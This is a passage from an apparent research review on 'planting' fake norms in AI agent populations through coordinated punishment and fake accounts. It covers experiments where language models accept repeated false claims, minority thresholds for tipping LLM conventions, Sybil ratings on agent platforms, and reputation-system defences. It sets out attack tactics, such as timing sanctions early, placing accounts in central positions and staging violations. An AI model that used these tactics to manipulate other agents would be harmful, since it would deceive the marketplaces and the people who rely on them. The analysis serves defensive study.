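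Partly dependent reports deserve some extra weight. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source were worth when each alone was right 65% of the time. The answer fell from 3 to 1.70, 1.27 and finally 1 as the dependence between them rose from zero to complete. Ratings from friends who complain about morning listings over lunch and then each leave a bad rating belong somewhere in the middle of that range. Counting every group once can also reduce accuracy. When the reports were independent, an instruction to count each source once made the probability estimates of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol less accurate.

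The newcomer can't correct the error by studying the ratings more closely. Bara proves this with two reports that agree, each from a source that is right 70% of the time. If one source copies the other, the probability that the reports are right is still 70%. If the sources are independent, it is about 85%. The reports look identical in both cases, so no method that uses only the reports can give the right answer in both.

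Cranefield's learner makes the error in an unusually simple form because it cannot tell sanctioners apart. Ten accounts scolding one seller influence it no more than one account would, so the firm needs false identities only for learners that can tell the accounts apart.

Some language models are more likely to believe a false claim when several reports repeat it, even if they are told the reports are copies. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed models news reports containing false claims about invented people. Phi4, a small Microsoft model, accepted 21% of the claims after one report, 62% after three identical reports from one outlet and 90% when the three came from different outlets. A note explaining that all three were reprints of one story made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, rejected every false claim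 when it had the note. Without the note, it accepted 76% after three identical reports and all of them when the wording varied. A coalition whose accounts write their own complaints would also benefit from varied wording.

More repetition does not always help the attacker. Phi4 accepted only half of the lies when given ten identical copies, perhaps because so much repetition looked suspicious.

The researchers also simulated two outlets that agreed on a lie without copying each other, which is closer to what the firm does. A rule of believing any claim with two separate sources accepted all of these lies but only half of the true claims. These experiments all concern reports of facts, whereas a one-star rating expresses disapproval without asserting anything. But a newcomer that counts how many accounts disapprove would face the same problem.

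### Limits of the model

The odds in these examples show how the formulas behave and don't forecast what a deployed agent would do. The learner compares each rule separately with the hypothesis that there are no norms. A real newcomer would already know that the market bans counterfeits and late shipping, and could use those rules to set its expectations. If buyers and sellers punished nine late shipments out of ten, a rule that drew punishment only 30% of the time would look weak. The model leaves out this comparison because its rates of enforcement and stray punishment are fixed for the whole society.

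A learner can also follow a rule without believing it. The published learner obeyed its highest-ranked rules whatever their odds, so three punishments might change the tolerant learner's behavior even though they leave the rule just short of even odds.

Language models can be harder or easier to fool than the arithmetic predicts. In the debate experiments by Wynn and colleagues, a newcomer that had only a memory of past conversations largely failed to follow the hidden norm, even with help from a leading model. It improved when the researchers added a separate component for working out norms. A coalition might therefore punish with perfect consistency and still fail to teach a fake norm to a newcomer without that component.

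The order of events also affects what language models learn. Cranefield's learner reaches the same odds whenever the punishments come. In the simulated café built by Li and colleagues, however, the stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 of 200 steps and then mostly levelled off, although violations and sanctions continued. A coalition facing such a newcomer should concentrate its punishments in the first few days, before the newcomer's beliefs settle.

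## Can a planted norm spread through a group and enforce itself?

So far, the firm in the marketplace has had to do all the punishing itself. Its costs would fall if the agents it fooled also punished early listings, because newcomers could then learn the noon rule from those agents' sanctions. An agent that only obeys the rule helps the firm much less. The rule can spread on its own only if learners also punish violations, and some researchers deliberately build learners that do.

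### Agents that punish in line with the group

The berry-planting agents in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* are an example. Under their design, the Classifier Norm Model, each agent has a neural network, called a classifier, that estimates from a scene the probability that the group would punish what another agent has been doing. The classifier learns from a public record of each time one agent was close enough to zap another. A zap counts as disapproval, and not zapping counts as approval. The researchers compare this to counting every moment when a driver could honk at someone but doesn't as approval.

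Training adjusts the classifier's estimates to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. For each kind of scene, the best estimate is the share of those scenes that ended in a zap. If agents zapped blue-berry planters three times out of ten, the estimate would settle near 0.3.

The design also gives agents a motive to punish. An agent earns a bonus for zapping someone when its classifier estimates the chance of disapproval at 0.5 or higher. It receives a penalty for zapping when the estimate is lower, and in most of the experiments the penalty was twice the bonus. Not zapping brings neither. Agents also lose reward when others zap them, so they learn to avoid whatever the group punishes.

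The researchers tested these agents in a game where they plant red, green or blue berries in shared patches. A colour grows faster the more patches it occupies, so the group does best by planting a single colour. Half of the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, half get twice as much from green, and none prefer blue. Over 20 runs, groups using the Classifier Norm Model planted one colour in more than half of the patches on average. They also got more reward than groups of ordinary learning agents, even after subtracting the reward they lost through punishment.

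Some of these groups settled on blue. Early in training, agents act almost at random and zap one another partly to get at berries, so the record of punishments is mostly noise. The classifiers learn any weak pattern in that record, the bonus rewards agents for punishing in line with it, and their punishments strengthen the pattern. The researchers call this a bandwagon effect. If agents happen to plant a lot of blue at the start and zap those who plant nothing, blue becomes the approved colour, and anyone who later switches to red or green risks punishment.

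A coalition would try to create that early pattern on purpose. The researchers did not test this, but the blue runs show that a group can end up enforcing a choice that none of its members wanted.

The timing of such an attack would matter, because the researchers stop each classifier from learning after 50 million steps, while the rest of the agent keeps learning for well over 100 million more. A coalition that planted a rule before the cut-off could then stop punishing, and later tolerance by honest members would not correct the classifiers. A coalition that arrived after the cut-off could not change them.

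The researchers froze the classifiers because continuous learning had worked poorly in a second game, the only one where they tested it. In that game, agents clean up pollution so that apples will grow. When the classifiers never stopped learning, the group's earnings rose early and then fell quickly. One possible reason is that agents kept zapping cooperative neighbours by accident, and the classifiers learned to treat this as correct. Another is that a rule everyone obeys produces no violations to learn from, so the classifiers forget it. The noon rule could fade in the same way once sellers stopped listing in the morning, and the firm would have to stage an occasional violation to maintain it.

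In the same game, agents that learned only from sanctions they saw themselves did worse than agents with the full public record, but better than agents without classifiers. A public record would also help an attacker, because the coalition could stage a punishment once and every learner would see it.

### How much of the punishing must the coalition do?

Suppose a coalition has a share *q* of the opportunities to punish morning listings and always uses them, while honest members punish at a rate *b*. The record then shows punishment on a share *q* + (1 − *q*) × *b* of all occasions. This share reaches the 0.5 threshold when *q* = (0.5 − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

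| Honest members punish morning listings at a rate of | Share of opportunities the coalition needs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 20% | 38% |
| 30% | 29% |
| 40% | 17% |

The rate at which honest sellers punish morning listings includes punishment for any reason, such as a bad rating for a camera that arrived broken but happened to go on sale at nine. If the firm's 6% of accounts gave it 6% of the opportunities to punish, it would succeed only if honest sellers already punished about 47% of morning listings.

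This learner is much harder to fool than the tolerant Bayesian learner, which was fooled by only four punished listings out of thirty. But it would miss many real norms. Reddit's moderators removed about one in ten of the comments that broke widely shared norms, and at that rate a classifier with a threshold of 50% would treat personal attacks as approved. A designer could lower the threshold to 10% to catch such norms. If honest sellers then punished 5% of morning listings for unrelated reasons, the coalition would need to punish at only 5.3% of its opportunities, and the firm's twelve accounts would be enough.

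The result also depends on what counts as an opportunity. If every seller who could have rated a listing counts, the 188 other sellers who stayed silent outweigh the firm's complaints. But a designer might record only whether each listing drew any punishment. The firm's first week would then show nine punished morning listings out of thirty. If each of its twelve accounts also posted one early listing for the others to scold, the total would rise to twenty-one out of forty-two, or half. In the berry game, an agent can zap only those within range, so a coalition could similarly raise the punished share by staging violations far from honest agents.

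The public record in these games includes each punisher's identity, but the classifier's training formula uses only the scene and the outcome. This learner, like Cranefield's, therefore cannot tell punishers apart.

Once the classifiers cross the threshold, honest sellers start to punish morning listings at a higher rate. Suppose that agents who have learned the noon rule punish 90% of the morning listings they could punish, and other honest sellers punish 10%. If the firm then closed all its accounts, the rule would survive as long as at least 94 of the remaining 188 sellers had learned it. The coalition therefore needs its high share only at the start, provided that enough of the market's sellers are agents that learn in this way.

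All of this assumes that the classifier can recognise a morning listing. The classifier in the experiments takes a single image as input, so it can learn only rules about acts that leave a visible trace. In the game, planting leaves a trace because each agent turns the colour of the berry it last planted. A marketplace agent would need the hour of each listing in its input.

### Learning to enforce a pointless rule

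The berry game leaves the choice of rule to the group. In *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) fixed the rules in advance and studied how agents learn to enforce and obey them. Eight agents forage for berries worth four points each. Pink berries are poisonous, but the poison takes effect only after 100 steps, and from then on every berry the agent eats is worth one point. Because of the delay, agents almost never learn on their own that pink berries are the cause.

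In some groups, the researchers made pink berries taboo. An agent that eats one then appears to the others in a different colour. An agent that zaps another normally loses 20 points and its target loses 35, but an agent that zaps one marked this way gains 15. In other groups, the researchers also made a harmless green berry taboo in the same way.

Agents in these groups learned to enforce and obey both taboos. They first stopped zapping innocent neighbours, then became better at zapping marked ones, and only afterwards began to avoid the forbidden berries. The researchers also put individual agents alone in a room with only one berry. Agents from the groups with two taboos avoided the green berry even there, where nobody could punish them for eating it.

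Groups that also had the pointless green taboo spent less time poisoned than groups with only the pink taboo, and they earned more in total during the middle of training, though not by the end. Köster and colleagues attribute this to the extra practice the green taboo gave agents in punishing offenders. Obeying a rule requires an agent to recognise that particular violation, but chasing and zapping an offender works the same way for every rule.

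People may also carry habits of punishment from one rule to another. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* investigates whether people who watch others punish certain violations learn general rules of enforcement and apply them to new violations.

If enforcement transfers in this way, a group that already polices itself well may be a better target than a disorderly one. Agents that know how to find and punish sellers of counterfeits would only have to learn that morning listings are forbidden too. However, the game in this experiment marked the offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them. The agents didn't infer the taboos from anyone's behaviour. A coalition can't mark offenders or reward punishment across the marketplace in this way, so it would need agents that already have a reason to punish, such as the bonus in the Classifier Norm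 Model.

### People who enforce rules they dislike

Theories of human cooperation also suggest that punishment can sustain rules of almost any content. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) presents a well-known model in which a group can keep up a behaviour that leaves those who do it worse off and benefits nobody. This works if members punish both those who break the rule and those who fail to punish, because each member then does best by obeying and punishing.

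Researchers disagree about how readily people take up arbitrary norms. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, contrast two families of theories. One holds that people have a general psychology for learning arbitrary norms, and that groups whose norms happen to support cooperation do better. The other holds that people everywhere share a specialised psychology for group cooperation. If the second is right, people may resist pointless rules more than a software learner that adopts whatever rules its group enforces.

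Boyd and Richerson's result concerns rules that most of a group already enforces, whereas a planted norm begins with a handful of supporters. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) simulated a norm that starts this way in *The Emperor's Dilemma*. Their model places 1,000 agents on a grid. Five believe in a rule, and the other 995 privately oppose it. The pressure on each agent is the share of its eight neighbours who push for the rule minus the share who push against it. A sceptic obeys when this pressure exceeds the strength of its opposition, which ranges from 0 to 0.38. It begins to punish others when the pressure exceeds its opposition by more than 0.125, which represents the added burden of enforcing.

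According to Centola and colleagues, sceptics who conform only to win approval worry that others can tell, so they punish someone else as an easy way to look sincere. The researchers call this false enforcement.

If three of a sceptic's neighbours push for the rule and none push against it, the pressure is 0.375, which is enough to turn about two-thirds of sceptics into enforcers. These enforcers then pressure their own neighbours. When the five believers live next to one another, the rule usually spreads through nearly the whole population, after which the believers can stop enforcing it or leave. Adding five equally stubborn opponents does not prevent this.

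The same five believers fail to spread the norm if they are scattered at random. They also fail if every agent can see all the others; believers then have little effect until they make up about a third of the population. Long-distance ties between neighbourhoods also hinder the spread, probably because they link agents who face pressure with agents who face none.

The case that applies to the marketplace depends on whose ratings the sellers' agents consult. If every agent reads all the ratings, the firm's 6% is far too small. If agents mostly watch their regular trading partners, the firm would do better to concentrate its accounts around a few sellers than to spread them across the market. The noon rule would also meet less resistance than the rule in the simulation, since most sellers have no opinion about listing times. In this model, an agent with eight neighbours and almost no opposition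 to the rule would obey it once one neighbour pushed for it, and would start punishing others once two did.

Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, tested the psychology behind the model. In one experiment, participants in a wine tasting had reason to doubt the verdict the group had agreed on. Those who went along with the group under social pressure then publicly criticised the one person who had not. People who evaluated an academic text in a second experiment did the same. In a third, enforcing a norm was an effective way to convince others that the enforcer truly supported it.

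Such displays can also arouse suspicion. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2019), in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, cite evidence that audiences are often aware that someone may enforce a norm to hide their own violations. A coalition account that kept scolding strangers about listing times might therefore fail to convince anyone.

These experiments concern people who want to seem sincere. The agents in the berry game have no private doubts to hide. They enforce the rule because doing so earns a bonus. A cascade may therefore occur among software agents without anxiety or disagreement if the system rewards them for punishing what they think others would punish.

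### How large must a coalition be?

Other research measures how large a committed minority must be to change a convention. When human volunteers try to agree on a name for something, a minority that always uses a different name can win over the rest once it makes up about 25% of the group. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) cites this result, along with theoretical estimates of 10% to 40% and studies of real linguistic and social change in which minorities as small as 0.3% succeeded.

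Ashery and colleagues ran a similar game with language models. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they differed. Each agent had a record of its last few rounds but no information about whom it was playing. After a whole population had settled on one letter, the researchers introduced agents that always chose the other letter.

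The size of the committed minority needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The lowest figure came from populations of 48 agents running Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, where a single committed agent was enough. The highest came from an older Meta model, Llama-2-70b-Chat. Populations running Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needed no committed agents, because the agents abandoned the weaker letter by themselves.

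Individual agents in these tests initially showed no significant preference for either letter. They came to favor one only as they reacted to their history of matches and mismatches. A designer who tested one agent at a time would miss this weakness, but an attacker with access to the same model could privately run a population of agents and look for a version of its rule that spreads easily.

Flint and colleagues, who found the same imbalance between words, also showed how a minority might get around a high threshold by moving the population first to a third word and then to the word the minority wants. Sometimes each step takes a smaller minority than the direct change, and sometimes the detour allows a change that no minority could achieve directly. But such routes are rare. The combined size of the two minorities was smaller than the minority needed for a direct change in fewer than 10%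 of the possible two-step routes.

A minority can also unsettle the old convention by briefly promoting a third word, then switch to its target word before the third one is fully established. In one example with agents running Alibaba Cloud's Qwen model, changing the convention directly required 17% of the population, but a minority of 14% succeeded this way. If the minority switched too early, the old word survived, and if it switched too late, the population settled on the third word.

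These detours apply to alternative norms for the same decision, such as when to list goods. The firm might find it easier to move sellers from one customary listing hour to another in two stages. But a market can have both a listing hour and a minimum price, so the results don't show that planting the noon rule would make it easier to plant a price floor.

The position of the committed agents may matter as much as their number. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 10,000 agents whose choices followed patterns extracted from four language models. In a network where a few agents had far more contacts than the rest, the median minority needed was 3% of the population when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they held random positions, and 35% when they held the least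 connected ones.

Most of the models were also easier to tip in a network than in a population where anyone could meet anyone. For agents based on Microsoft's Phi-4, the median minority needed to overturn the stronger of two conventions fell from 29% to 13% when each agent had only four contacts. It rose from 24% to 31% for agents based on Llama 3.1.

By these figures, a coalition with 6% of the accounts would usually be too small to spread a norm if its accounts were placed at random, but often large enough if they held the best-connected positions. New accounts rarely start with many contacts, but a firm could gain them by selling popular goods cheaply.

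The comparison is loose, though, because the committed agents in these studies influence others only by example and never sanction anyone. Agents lose points for a mismatch under the rules of the game, not because anyone disapproves.

The naming games also differ from the marketplace in their incentives. Agents in the games gain by matching one another, so as a minority grows, everyone else gains more by using its word. A seller gains nothing by listing at the same hour as other sellers, so if the firm listed all its goods after lunch but punished nobody, others would have little reason to follow. But the firm has no established listing hour to overturn, which may make its task easier.

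The threshold also varies among the simulations with punishers. Four punishers among 100 agents were enough to spread the norm against litter, as were five adjacent believers among 1,000 in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, but in the Classifier Norm Model a coalition could need 44% of the opportunities to punish. These differences come mostly from how members learn and whom they observe, so the number of accounts in a coalition would be a poor predictor of whether it can succeed.

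### When honest members enforce the rule

Suppose the firm succeeds, and 150 of the 188 honest sellers now leave bad ratings for anyone who lists before noon. A newcomer that concludes the market has a noon rule is then correct. The sellers are strangers who punish the same act because others have punished it before, which meets Leibo and colleagues' definition of a norm.

Muralidharan and colleagues set a more demanding standard by also examining what members believe one ought to do. In their experiments with language-model agents, these beliefs converged less than beliefs about what others typically do. When agents could discuss their contributions, for example, their estimates of the typical amount differed by about 0.1 on a ten-point scale by the final rounds, while their views of the proper amount differed by about 0.3. Sellers might agree that nobody lists before noon but disagree about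 whether listing earlier is wrong.

But a norm doesn't require every member to endorse it. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* summarises the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's view that people follow a social norm on condition that others who matter to them follow or approve of it. They can follow it for purely practical reasons, such as fear of punishment. By that standard, sellers who wait until noon only to protect their ratings are still following a norm.

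Each seller's belief about the others may still be false. If all 150 sellers punish early listings because they think everyone else objects, though none of them actually objects, psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) studied how new public information, such as an election result, can quickly erode norms. A published survey showing that nobody minds morning listings might similarly erode the noon rule.

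Willer and colleagues give a reason to expect slower change. A norm that rests only on mistaken beliefs is fragile, but enforcement adds real penalties. A seller who reads the survey may still expect bad ratings for listing at nine and wait for someone else to go first.

Sincere belief can make a planted rule less durable. In one version of the model in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, sceptics who went along with the rule could become true believers, and the rule then collapsed. Believers punish only when too many of their neighbours disobey, whereas insincere members keep punishing to protect themselves. Converts who saw everyone complying presumably stopped enforcing the rule, so the remaining sceptics were no longer under pressure to comply.

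A survey of private opinions might reveal nothing among agents like those in the berry game, because each agent predicts what the others will punish and acts on the prediction. None of them objects to morning listings, but none privately opposes the noon rule either. The norm in favour of blue berries arose from random early behaviour, and few people would call it fake for that reason. The noon rule began with deception, but once honest agents enforce it, it works in the same way.

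Calling the rule fake at that point is therefore a judgement about its history. That history still matters for deciding whether the firm should compensate the rivals it drove out, but a newcomer can no longer use it to predict how the market will treat an early listing. The practical question is whether punishment would continue without the coalition. While the firm does most of the punishing, closing its accounts could end the rule, just as the norm against litter disappeared from a simulated park after the last punisher left. Once honest sellers have taken over, the competitor whose warehouse uploads stock at dawn would still lose trade even if the market closed all twelve accounts.

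## Has anything like this happened outside simulations?

Nobody appears to have documented a planted norm in a deployed system. The attack needs coordinated punishers, false identities, punishment of one chosen kind of act, and a machine that learns a norm from that punishment. Each of these exists, but no case described here combines all four.

| Case | Coordination | False identities | Punishment of one kind of act | A machine learned a norm from it |
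|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints about token posts on Moltbook | None shown | None shown | Yes | None shown |
| The token posts themselves | Probably some | Probably some | No punishment | An AI judge labelled some of them norms |
| Ratings in a public registry of AI agents | Probably widespread | Probably widespread | No | Not studied |
| Mass reporting of government critics | Yes | Yes | Partly | None reported |
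| Norms mined from news reports | None shown | None shown | No, many kinds | Yes |

### Agents scolding agents on Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-like social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Agents post, comment, vote and form communities, and the people who set up the agents are only supposed to watch.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers the first month of activity by 148,335 agents, who wrote just over a million posts. Short machine-readable commands for trading "mbc-20" tokens made up 57.2% of those posts. On 9 February alone, agents published 356,389 of these commands, 96% of that day's posts.

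The researchers found 886 posts about the token traffic outside cryptocurrency communities, and 305 of them complained about it. One agent wrote that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Complaints also came from 30 communities that had received no token posts.

A newcomer could correctly infer from this that agents on Moltbook dislike token spam. The rule against it isn't arbitrary, because the flood made the site harder to use, and there is no sign that the complainers were colluding. The signal was also faint, because there were roughly 2,000 token posts for every complaint, and the complaints were separate posts about the flood that may not have named any offender.

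Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, searched 39,026 posts for words that tell a reader to do something, such as "run", "must" or "how to", and found them in 18.4%. They then searched 5,712 comments for warnings such as "unsafe" or "don't do this". Warnings made up a larger share of the comments on posts with instructions than on other posts, although most comments on both kinds of post were neutral.

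The method is crude. A post counts as an instruction if it contains the word "use" once, so long posts are more likely to qualify whether or not they propose anything risky. A comment that repeats the word "risky" from the post above it may not be a rebuke. The result suggests that agents warn one another selectively, but it doesn't show that any agent changed its behaviour after a warning.

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, doubt that such exchanges reflect much social life. In 40 days of data, they found no evidence of agents enforcing community norms. Posts received 19,340 downvotes against 3.16 million upvotes, and 6.7 million comments received only 1,084 downvotes in total. Half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds of the post, and a classifier labeled about 65% of comments as having no argumentative connection to the post they answered.

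These findings are compatible with the other two studies. A few hundred complaints can easily go unnoticed among more than a million posts, and votes would not reveal them. But Zerhoudi and colleagues also offer a different explanation for the agents' behavior, based on their instructions. Every half hour, an agent fetches a file of instructions from Moltbook and works through it. The platform's files had long recommended upvoting good posts and correcting wrong ones, but agents mostly ignored this advice until upvoting became an explicit step. Owners also write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, according to *When Agents Talk* (2026). An agent that scolds a spammer may therefore be following its owner's instructions rather than a norm it picked up from other agents.

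The token flood gives a rough test of which influence is stronger. On 14 February, the platform added a line to its instructions forbidding cryptocurrency promotion in the largest community. Daily cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83%, from about 24,000 to 4,200. But other posting also fell, so cryptocurrency's share of the community's posts only dropped from 40.5% to 35.7%. No one has shown that the complaints had even this modest an effect.

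Feng and colleagues present evidence that agents respond to approval. Of the 9,214 agents they could test, 71% moved further from their stated interests in their writing after their most upvoted post. But they also found that agents drift from their stated interests over time anyway, so the upvotes may have contributed little to the change. No study here shows Moltbook agents learning a prohibition from one another's disapproval.

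If a learner did join such a network, a coalition's downvotes would have few others to outweigh. The 1,084 downvotes on comments average about 27 a day across the whole site. A coalition that cast 30 a day, all on one harmless kind of comment, would supply more than half of the downvotes seen by a newcomer who learned from votes.

### A flood that passed for a norm

The nearest thing to a fooled norm learner on Moltbook is a language model that researchers used to study the site. To find out whether communities had norms, Feng and colleagues grouped similar posts within each community and gave the model the ten most typical posts from each group. The model judged that 406 of the 861 groups showed a clear norm. Some of these groups consisted almost entirely of token commands.

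The researchers treat this as a successful check on the judge because it correctly described what those groups posted. But the judge was looking for recurring patterns and had no information about punishment, so it could not distinguish a norm from a habit or from a script running on many accounts. Anyone who posted the same thing often enough could have created a "norm" by this test, though there is no evidence that anyone was trying to.

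The number of parties behind the flood is uncertain. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, examined about 27,000 agents from the site's first days and found signs of coordination in 13.7% of them. One family of accounts had 141 numbered versions of the same name. Two other agents were active in nearly all the same ten-minute periods. The largest operation the researchers identified posted one token command 2,411 times under 136 names. This last example is weaker evidence of coordination than it looks, because the command has a fixed format and strangers who wanted the same token would have posted identical text.

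Estimates of how many people stand behind the agents also conflict. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which lists instilling norms among the possible aims of a Sybil attack, cites security researchers who traced over 1.5 million Moltbook agents to only about 17,000 people, or nearly 90 agents each. Zerhoudi and colleagues instead counted the X accounts that owners had linked to their agents. Almost every account had exactly one agent, so they conclude that Moltbook has no bot farms. That doesn't follow, because one person could control many accounts. About 71% of the linked accounts had a default picture and no biography, as a single operator's throwaway accounts would.

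### Ratings at a fraction of a cent

ERC-8004 is a closer match to the hypothetical marketplace. It is a public registry where AI agents can look up one another's ratings before doing business, and it runs on several blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the registry's records on three of those blockchains up to May 2026.

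An agent's owner cannot rate it, but can open a new account and rate it from there. To detect this, the researchers traced who first put money into each reviewer's account and grouped reviewers with a common source. This flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. The test might also flag unrelated reviewers who got their first funds from the same exchange, so these percentages may be too high. However, many of the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels as they moved from agent to agent.

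Without the flagged ratings, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have no ratings. A newcomer that took this registry's ratings as the community's opinion would mostly be relying on accounts that look coordinated.

Punishment is cheap there too. A rating typically cost 5.5 US cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base, so the nine punishments in the noon example would cost about 50 cents on Ethereum and less than three cents on Base. But most of the flagged activity looks like automated reputation-building. On BNB Smart Chain, the flagged ratings lowered scores by about nine points for the typical agent that had both flagged and unflagged ratings, but Xiong and colleagues don't report that the reviewers were punishing any particular conduct.

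It would also be hard to plant a rule through the registry. Each rating is attached to an agent, and at least 98.7% of the records on each blockchain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. A learner would see that a seller got a low score, but not what the seller had done. The coalition could get around this by giving the reason in the free-text labels that accompany each score. It is unknown whether any agent has changed its behaviour because of these ratings, since the researchers did not study their effects.

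### Mass reporting on human platforms

Coordinated punishment by people is well documented. Gleicher (2021), in *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report*, describes mass reporting as people working together to report an account or a post so that the platform wrongly removes it. Meta took down a network in Vietnam that did this to activists and other critics of the government. Its members filed hundreds, sometimes thousands, of complaints against their targets, using mainly real and duplicate accounts. According to Engadget's *Facebook details its takedown of a mass-harassment network*, they also copied a target's account and used the copy to report the original as an impostor. JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023) describes a network linked to the Bolivian government that combined fake accounts with mass reporting of opposition figures.

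OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a larger operation, revealed when a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert operations against dissidents. The reports suggested that at least hundreds of staff were running thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms. Such documents may exaggerate, but OpenAI found online activity consistent with some of the tactics in them. One tactic was to report dissidents' accounts for invented offences. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* adds that the operators forged evidence for these complaints and tried to provoke people into angry replies that they could report in bulk.

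These campaigns were coordinated and used false identities, but they mostly made false accusations under existing rules. The provoked replies are more like the marketplace firm's staged early listings, because the operators made sure there was something to punish.

The choice of targets matters more for a norm learner. The Vietnamese network targeted people because they had criticised the government. A machine that saw only which posts were removed and which stayed up could infer that the platform forbids such criticism, even if every complaint alleged something else, such as impersonation. The organisers would then have planted a rule without intending to. None of these sources reports that anyone trained a model on the resulting removals, so this is hypothetical.

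Complaints to a platform are also private, so the public sees a punishment only if the platform acts. A coalition therefore has to fool the moderators before it can fool a learner. The agents simulated by Ye and Steinhardt could similarly get another agent banned by reporting it.

False identities are plentiful. In September, Meta (2026) reported finding about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan. Meta thinks they were probably being kept until they were old enough to sell as established accounts. A learner that trusted old accounts more than new ones would have little protection against someone who bought accounts like these.

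### Machines that learn norms from public records

*Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database* applies a norm learner to records that nobody had prepared for it. GDELT is a database of world events that software extracts from news reports. The researchers arranged a year of dealings between pairs of governments into 513,906 sequences of related events. They sorted the events into 20 broad types, such as "consult", "threaten" and "provide aid", and counted disapproving, rejecting and reducing relations as sanctions.

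The learner compared 1,640 candidate rules with the hypothesis of no norms, and 173 were more likely than that hypothesis. Nearly all of the 173 were obligations triggered by one country's action, such as a duty to consult a country that has consulted you. The top-ranked rule was a general duty to consult the other country. Governments complied with it in only 22.5% of sequences, and sanctions followed about 1% of the violations.

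That is far less enforcement than Cranefield and colleagues' original learner assumed. This version estimates from the data how often countries obey and enforce each rule, so rare punishment hardly counts against a rule. It also cannot check what a sanction was for. If one government denounces another over a border dispute, and that sequence of events includes no consultation between them, the denunciation can count as punishment for failing to consult. The researchers say social scientists would need to validate the norms.

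An attacker would need a way to get events into the news that GDELT monitors. A government can already do this by denouncing other countries whenever they do the thing the government wants to make taboo. Someone who controlled a news outlet could do it more subtly, by publishing an article that mentions the chosen act alongside an unrelated denunciation. The method treats two events as related if one news item mentions both, so the denunciation could look like a response to the act.

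Repeated coverage would also help. Some events appeared in so many stories that they linked unrelated sequences. When an event had more than 250 mentions, the researchers therefore made a separate copy of it for each one. A denunciation carried by 300 outlets would appear in the data 300 times, which is the same error as counting one firm's decision nine times.

No one has reported an attempt of this kind. An attacker would have little to gain, since the study was an experiment and no government or company is known to act on its output. The learner's 20 event types would also limit which rules an attacker could plant. The learner can represent "do not threaten a country that has given you aid", but nothing as specific as a ban on listing before noon.

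Online forums offer finer detail, because a classifier trained on moderators' removals or on users' votes could learn a rule about almost anything people write. A coalition would have to take over a moderator's account or persuade moderators to remove the chosen kind of comment to corrupt the removals. It might not have to succeed often, because a Bayesian learner that expected enforcement as patchy as Reddit's in 2020 would break even at a removal rate of about 4%. Corrupting the votes requires only accounts that are allowed to vote, but the coalition has to act before the developers collect their training data.

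## Which defences carry over from reputation systems?

Marketplaces had trouble with bought reviews and fake accounts long before anyone built a norm learner, and much of the research on stopping them concerns reputation systems, which collect reports about the members of a network and give each member a score. *Addressing Common Vulnerabilities of Reputation Systems for Electronic Commerce* (Yao, Ruohomaa and Xu, 2012) describes this score as an expectation of how a member will act, based on its past behaviour.

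The simplest reputation systems add a point for every good rating and subtract one for every bad rating. EigenTrust, a system for file-sharing networks, also weights each rating by how much the rater is trusted. Suppose a buyer gives 80% of her trust to Bob and 20% to Carl. Bob gives half of his trust to Dora, and Carl gives Dora all of his. The buyer's trust in Dora, whom she has never met, is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.6. EigenTrust repeats this step with friends of friends until every member arrives at the same scores.

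Like a reputation system, the newcomer inferring norms in the marketplace pools the opinions of strangers, but it uses them to judge a kind of act, such as listing before noon, instead of a seller. An attacker who can corrupt the pool of opinions can distort either judgment.

### Familiar attacks on a new target

*A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, by Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. One type is slander, in which attackers file false reports to lower someone's score. The firm in the marketplace tries to discredit an act instead of a person, and this defeats the usual remedies. TrustGuard, for example, accepts a rating only with signed proof that the two parties did business. The firm can meet this requirement by buying something small from every seller it punishes, and its complaints about the hour will all be accurate.

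Other systems avoid slander by counting only praise. A norm learner could similarly ignore punishments and learn only from compliance, but the firm can stage compliance too, and honest members could no longer teach the newcomer by objecting. A third remedy is to rely only on direct experience. This works for a buyer, who knows whether the camera arrived, but not for a norm learner, because the coalition can manipulate the newcomer's experience by punishing it directly.

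In self-promotion, colluding accounts raise one another's scores, often through real transactions among themselves. In the marketplace, one of the firm's accounts could scold a seller and two more could endorse the scolding, so that the first would look respected. This helps the firm only if the learner gives some sanctioners more weight than others. Cranefield's learner cannot do this because it doesn't record who the sanctioners are.

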